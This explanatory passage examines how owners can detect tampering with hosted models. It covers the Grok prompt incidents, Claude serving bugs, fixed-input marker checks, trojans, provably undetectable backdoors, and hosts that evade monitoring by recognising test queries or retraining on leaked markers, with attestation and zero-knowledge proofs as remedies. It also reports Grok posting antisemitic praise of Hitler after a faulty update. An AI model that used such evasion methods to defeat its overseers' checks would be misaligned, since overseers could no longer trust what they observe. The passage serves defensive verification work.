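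The third change was xAI's own mistake. The company updated code upstream of Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, according to its explanation quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Grok went on to praise Hitler. xAI said the update was live for 16 hours and was "independent of the underlying language model", in a post reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that the system prompt had accidentally included an outdated instruction.

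The logprob study monitored xAI's models through the company's API, the interface that other programs use, so a new prompt for the bot on X would not have affected its results. Even if it had monitored the bot, 16 hours is short for its rule. Altered answers would have filled at most 16 of the 24 places in a day's sample, and the unaltered ones would have diluted the measured shift by at least a third. The four-day rule of Chauvin and colleagues would not have flagged the episode.

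Anthropic's faults in 2025 lasted longer but affected only some requests. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), users of Claude models began reporting worse answers in August and early September. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's status page, which dates one bug in Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact from 29 August. The Decoder reports that the system sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and picked lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic blamed "infrastructure bugs alone" in a postmortem quoted by Willison (2025), and denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

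Chauvin and colleagues report that 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected at the worst point. If each query had an independent 16% chance of reaching a faulty server, and a faulty server always gave a recognisably different answer to a marker, 18 queries would have had a 95% chance of revealing the problem.

Anthropic confirmed another set of changes in 2026, to its programming tool Claude Code. On 4 March it lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers, as The Decoder reports. On 26 March it set the tool to clear the model's older reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026), a bug made the tool clear it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt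 asking for shorter answers. This made the code worse, and the company withdrew the instruction four days later.

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but neither its own tests nor its staff's everyday use reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), this was because staff were using different builds of the tool from the public's, the bug appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the new instruction. A user, Stella Laurenzo, had meanwhile analysed 6,852 of the tool's session files, which came from real work and not from fixed inputs, and found that Claude was doing less research before it edited code. The changes did not affect the API, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), so markers sent through it would not have detected them.

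The table lists these cases together with the two confirmed changes that researchers' monitors picked up.

| Case | What changed | How it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on X, February 2025 | system prompt | an employee acted without approval |
| Grok on X, May 2025 | system prompt | somebody made an unauthorised edit |
| Grok on X, July 2025 | serving software and, through it, the prompt | xAI released a faulty update |
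| Claude, August to September 2025 | serving software | three bugs |
| Parasail, December 2025 | hardware | the host switched supplier after a machine failed |
| Mistral 7B at Together AI, January 2026 | the whole model, including its weights | the host replaced it and announced this |
| Claude Code, March to April 2026 | a default setting, session software and the system prompt | Anthropic's own updates, one with a bug |

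By the companies' accounts, the weights changed in only one of the seven cases, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout the other six. This is a practical reason to check outputs even when a host offers proof that the weights are intact.

### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm shows that the served system has changed, but not who changed it, why, or whether they were authorised. An employee edited Grok's prompt in February without permission, while the Anthropic engineers who made the same kind of technical change to Claude Code's prompt in April were authorised to do so. The models' answers would not reveal that difference.

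Further queries can sometimes narrow down what changed. Leshin and colleagues can tell which host is serving a model by comparing its answers with those of known hosts, and an owner could likewise compare the new answers with those of modified copies of the original model. If they match those of a 4-bit copy, quantisation is the likely cause. Chauvin and colleagues found that two hosts of the same model tend to share border inputs, while different models share very few, so losing nearly all of them at once suggests a new model. But a match with one candidate modification does not rule out untested ones.

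An owner with a log of authorised updates can also check whether one of them explains a changed label. Suppose the owner of a deterministic classifier checks it every hour, and a marker that returned its usual label at 2 a.m. returns a different one at 3 a.m. If the log lists a release at 2.30, the owner can run the marker through the released version to see whether it gives the new label. If the log lists no release, the owner has a one-hour period to investigate. Hourly checks make the log more useful than yearly rounds like those of the early studies, because over a year there would almost always be a release that could explain an alarm.

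A hypothetical example shows how much the log helps. Suppose legitimate changes occur 0.86 times per endpoint-year, the rate from logprob tracking, tampering occurs once in 1,000 endpoint-years, and the check catches both. For an outside user without access to the log, about one alarm in 860 is tampering. If a log accounts for 99% of the legitimate changes, about one in ten of the unexplained alarms is tampering, which is often enough to justify investigating each one.

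The log needs to cover the host's maintenance as well as the owner's releases, and to record approvals. A list of the model owner's own releases would not have included Parasail's failed machine. A log that lists changes without approvals could have made the February edit to Grok look routine, since an employee of the company made it.

Outsiders can sometimes do without a log if the company publishes the component that changed. People who read Grok's prompt in February could see the new instruction more clearly than any number of test queries would have shown it. After the May incident, xAI said it would publish its prompts on GitHub, where anyone can review each change.

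None of these studies has caught a confirmed case of tampering. The closest cases are the two edits to Grok's prompt that xAI said it had not approved, and users noticed their effects without comparing outputs to stored answers. The evidence that fixed inputs can reveal tampering therefore still comes from modifications that researchers made themselves. Logprob tracking and border inputs produced 45 alarms on live services, and a public record clearly explains one of them. The researchers cannot tell whether tampering caused any of the other 44.

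## Modifications that a check on fixed inputs can miss

A check that raises no alarm is also hard to interpret. An untouched model would return matching labels, but three other situations produce them too.

| What happened | Example | Stable by the definition? | Could better markers reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed, but not on the markers | the toy classifier now labels 8 "low", and the key holds only 4 and 5 | no | yes |
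| Labels changed only on inputs nobody would think to try | a face recogniser misidentifies anyone who wears one particular pair of glasses | no | only if labels also changed elsewhere |
| Weights changed, but no label did | the toy classifier's crossing moved from 4.5 to 4.7 | yes | no |

By Le Merrer and Trédan's definition, a check makes an error if it misses the changed label of 8 or the glasses, but not if it misses the shifted crossing. An owner may still want to know about the shift, because someone who was able to make a harmless change to the weights could later make a harmful one.

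### Slight flooring

To find where their own method stops working, Le Merrer and Trédan floored the plain MNIST network at thresholds from 0 to 0.1 in steps of 0.001. They compared keys made of random test images (SM) with keys made of test images whose labels flip when the weights are jittered (WGHT).

Accuracy did not fall noticeably until the threshold reached about 0.05. Below that, between 1% and 10% of WGHT's markers changed label, compared with between 0.01% and about 0.5% of SM's. WGHT is clearly better, but if each marker has a 1% chance of changing label, a key of 100 independent markers still misses the change 37% of the time.

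At a threshold of 0.004, neither key detected the change, although accuracy had moved by 0.02 percentage points and the model was therefore unstable. Le Merrer and Trédan point out that the published face-recognition trojan reduced accuracy by about a hundred times as much. That is only partly reassuring, because an intruder may need to change the label of only one particular face.

At 0.003, even accuracy stayed the same, and the paper calls the two models indistinguishable on the test set. However, models with equal accuracy can label individual images differently, and comparing the labels image by image would have shown whether these two did. Even if the labels had matched on all 10,000 test images, the flooring might have changed labels on other images.

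Such a small threshold has little effect because the weights it removes barely change each unit's sum. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, setting a weight of 0.003 to zero changes the sum by at most 0.003. Setting a hundred such weights in the same unit to zero changes it by at most 0.3, and usually by much less, because most of a digit image is background. The label changes only if these shifts add up to more than the winning class's lead.

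### Trojans with a secret trigger

A trojan is the hardest case because the owner has almost no chance of guessing the trigger. A 3 × 3 pixel patch fits into an MNIST image in 676 positions. With 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are about 4.7 × 10²¹ possible patches for each position.

The trigger may also be too ordinary to notice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan classifier. The firm then sells applicants a way to get any loan approved by adjusting the last digits of the amount they request. The bank can test the classifier on past applications and find nothing wrong.

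Markers still detect many trojans, because the retraining that plants a trojan usually moves the decision boundary elsewhere too. This is how images of random static revealed the MNIST trojan, and how a single sensitive sample detected the face-recognition trojan 94% of the time.

Detection therefore depends on a side effect, and smaller modifications have smaller side effects. Bai and colleagues found that changes aimed at individual images were the hardest to detect. A careful enough attacker might leave no side effect.

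Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the attacker's secret can feasibly find an input on which the original and altered models differ, even by querying both. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

An owner who has the original model still cannot solve this problem by searching more inputs. The original gives the correct label for every marker and helps the owner place markers on the boundary, but none of these markers will trigger the altered behaviour. The altered model is unstable by definition because inputs with different labels exist, but no practical set of queries will reveal this. A random sample still limits how many users' images can have new labels, but the attacker needs to change very few.

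The theorem covers only checks that query the model. Having the original barely helps the owner choose queries that would expose a backdoor like the one in the theorem, but an owner who can read the deployed file can detect the change by comparing the file's hash with the original's. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe backdoors that stay hidden from someone who inspects all the weights and the training data, at least for certain kinds of training. In that setting, though, the customer gets the model from an untrusted trainer and has no clean original to compare it with.

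A defender can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse adding random noise to every input before classifying it. This works only if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker alters an input, and the noise needed may ruin the classifier's accuracy. Further fine-tuning may also fail, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that some of their backdoors survive it.

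### Keeping the markers secret

An attacker who has the key can pass the check without an undetectable backdoor, by retraining the modified model until it gives the original label for every marker. Le Merrer and Trédan therefore assume that the attacker never sees the key. Two other groups tested attackers who knew how the owner makes markers.

He et al. gave the attacker an intact copy of a traffic-sign classifier, which the attacker used to make sensitive samples. The attacker then fine-tuned the tampered model on these samples, hoping that this would make the owner's samples insensitive too. Instead, the miss rate with one of the owner's samples fell from 12.26% to 4.82% for the attack that makes the model misread stop signs as any other sign, and from 2.20% to 0.02% for the attack that makes it misread them as one particular sign. He et al. explain that the extra training moved the model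 even further from the original, which made the change easier to detect with other sensitive samples. They assume that the attacker's samples differ from the owner's.

Bai and colleagues showed that an attacker can make leaked markers useless, but in the same test, detection with markers the attacker had not seen fell by only about 10%. They attribute the small drop to the markers' variety, since markers made from different images tend to lie near different parts of the boundary.

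The two groups used different networks, attacks and markers, so it is unclear why trying to evade the check made detection easier in one study and slightly harder in the other. Each group tried only one way to evade the check, and a more inventive attacker might do better. But the results suggest that an owner can still detect changes when the attacker knows the method, as long as the markers stay secret.

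Markers are hard to keep secret because every check sends them to the host. Some proposals also have a trusted third party give markers to anyone who wants to verify the model, and Bai and colleagues expect attackers to collect some from confederates. An owner who has the original model can discard markers after use and label new ones with it. Bai and colleagues' method takes 0.17 seconds to make a marker for a small network, so 500 new ones take under a minute and a half. The inputs are then no longer fixed, but the owner still compares each answer with the original model's. A customer who never had the original must keep reusing the old markers.

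New markers do not help if the host can recognise the type. Random static does not look like a camera image, and even carefully disguised markers often stood out from ordinary photographs in Hoque and colleagues' tests. Ordinary photographs are harder to spot, but at the average rates in those tests they need 63 queries instead of 7. At Google's price in the early monitoring studies, 63 queries would cost less than ten cents, so an owner who distrusts the host may do better to use ordinary photographs and send them a few at a time.

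### Hosts that answer selectively

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studies hosts that charge for one language model and serve a cheaper one. Such a host might try to identify test queries and use the original model only for those. If it succeeds every time, the key has a sensitivity of zero, however many markers it contains. The service is still unstable by Le Merrer and Trédan's definition, because ordinary users get answers that differ from the original model's.

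A host might also send a random share of all queries to the cheaper model. If the original classifier is deterministic, this slows detection but does not prevent it. If half the markers trigger on the substitute and the host sends it a fifth of the queries, each marker query has a 10% chance of revealing the change. The owner then needs 44 markers instead of 7 for 99% sensitivity.

Random mixing is a bigger problem when an unchanged model's answers vary. Cai and colleagues applied Gao and colleagues' MMD test to mixtures of answers from a large Llama model and its 8-bit version. When a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version, the test detected a difference about as often as it would have raised a false alarm. In general, mixing in a fifth of the answers from a substitute shifts the distribution of answers a fifth as far as full substitution would, so a statistical test needs roughly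 25 times as many answers to detect the change.

Quantisation can be hard to detect from text even without mixing. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four language models from those of their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right 48.7% to 51.7% of the time, no better than chance.

A host can also make monitoring harder without changing any answers. In tests for *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities, and those endpoints could stop returning them at any time. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices in the study, this raises the yearly cost of sending one single-letter query an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70. That is still cheap, and OpenAI may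 have had reasons for the rule unrelated to monitoring.

According to the study, a host caught giving monitors special treatment would harm its reputation more than one that had made an undisclosed update. That risk may restrain a company, but not an intruder on its servers.

An owner who has the original model can get around selective answering by collecting real inputs from willing users, and the labels they received, and running the inputs through the original. The host cannot know in advance which answers the owner will examine. This can even expose a trojan, since the attacker has to include the trigger in an input to use it. If a door camera has kept an intruder's picture and the label it received, the original model will give the picture a different label, but this check happens after the door has opened.

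### Evidence from the host

Other remedies don't rely on outputs alone, but they all need the host's help. Le Merrer and Trédan mention remote attestation, which they note requires both parties to adopt a special system of challenges and responses.

Trusted hardware is the main way to provide attestation on a cloud server. The processor runs the model in an isolated area and signs a hash of its weights. By checking this hash, the owner can detect any change to the weights, including a backdoor that no query would find and a change that affects no label.

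Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor running Llama 3 8B. With 64 requests at once, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, a drop of just under 3%, and the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%, but a commercial host rarely handles one request at a time.

The host must have suitable chips, offer attestation, and run software whose hash outsiders can interpret, which in practice means open-source components. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the method does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The owner must also trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. The guarantee for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a blog post by the company noze. This exclusion matters because a dishonest host has physical access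 to the machine.

**TOPLOC** requires less trust in hardware but more work from the owner. The host records a compact fingerprint of the network's internal values as the model computes an answer. A verifier with the same weights repeats the computation and checks that the fingerprints roughly agree. The internal values can change even when the label does not, so the method can reveal changes that markers miss. But it must tolerate rounding differences between machines, which may hide the smallest changes.

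*FlashProve-Next* objects that customers of a closed model have neither the weights nor the full prompt. A model owner has the weights, so the method suits the owner much better than the public. The host has to record and hand over the fingerprints, and the owner needs the inputs and enough computing power to rerun each checked request.

In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe this kind of fingerprint as low-overhead but statistical. They also list replicated execution, in which several hosts process the same request and a referee settles disagreements. This works if at least one host is honest.

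**Zero-knowledge proofs** require no trust in a chip maker. The host publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then attaches a proof to each answer that the committed weights produced that answer. Since every user's answer can carry a proof, the host gains nothing by treating the owner's queries differently.

He et al. mention a 2017 protocol that could verify a classifier running on an untrusted cloud, but only if the network used polynomial activation functions. Newer systems can handle large language models, but they require a lot of computation. The table's figures for zkLLM come from Xia et al., and those for the other two systems come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026). The systems ran on different graphics processors, so the times are only roughly comparable.

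| System | Model | Proving time per token | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 0.39 seconds | under 200 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 0.023 seconds | 134.8 MiB |
| FlashProve (Anthropic) | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 seconds | 18.8 MB |

Solberg reports that a Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Checking the proof takes 19 seconds on one processor core. noze derives a similar ratio, 75, from published timings for a small network. At such a ratio, a proof for a small classifier that answers in a thousandth of a second would take less than a tenth of a second, which many owners could accept.

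If the host must be able to prove any past answer, the owner can request proofs for a random sample afterwards instead of for every answer. If 1% of answers came from a modified model, 459 proofs would reveal this with 99% probability and cost about $29 with Sable. Such an audit would almost certainly miss a trojan that alters one answer in a million, so catching it requires a proof for every answer that matters.

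The host also has to serve the whole-number approximation of the model that the proof covers. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the ordinary 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. Adopting the provable version is therefore a change under the definition of stability, and the owner needs a new snapshot. FlashProve's proofs hide the model's weights, but Sable's leak a little information about them. About 20,000 Sable proofs would reveal a secret model, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

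Some researchers reduce computing time by accepting weaker guarantees. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a computation by Llama 2 7B and 12 milliseconds to verify it. zkLLM takes 388 seconds to prove one. But the faster protocol relies on experimental evidence that different computations leave separable traces, whereas zkLLM relies on cryptographic assumptions.

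Another approach is to prove only a sample of the computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the host commits to the values that pass between the parts of the network, then proves selected parts. The researchers have applied this method to models with up to 70 billion weights, though the largest needed about 387 GB of memory. *FlashProve-Next* also proves a random sample, and it lets the host keep its usual arithmetic.

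When a proof checks only a sample of the computation, the chance of detecting a change depends on how much of the computation is wrong, just as it depends on the triggering ratio with markers. By default, *FlashProve-Next* guarantees detection only when at least half of the computation in a category is wrong, using 315 samples per answer. Lowering the threshold to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and multiplies the proof's overhead by about 6.6. These settings are reasonable for catching a host that saves money by running a smaller model, but an intruder who alters a single layer of a large network could stay below either threshold.
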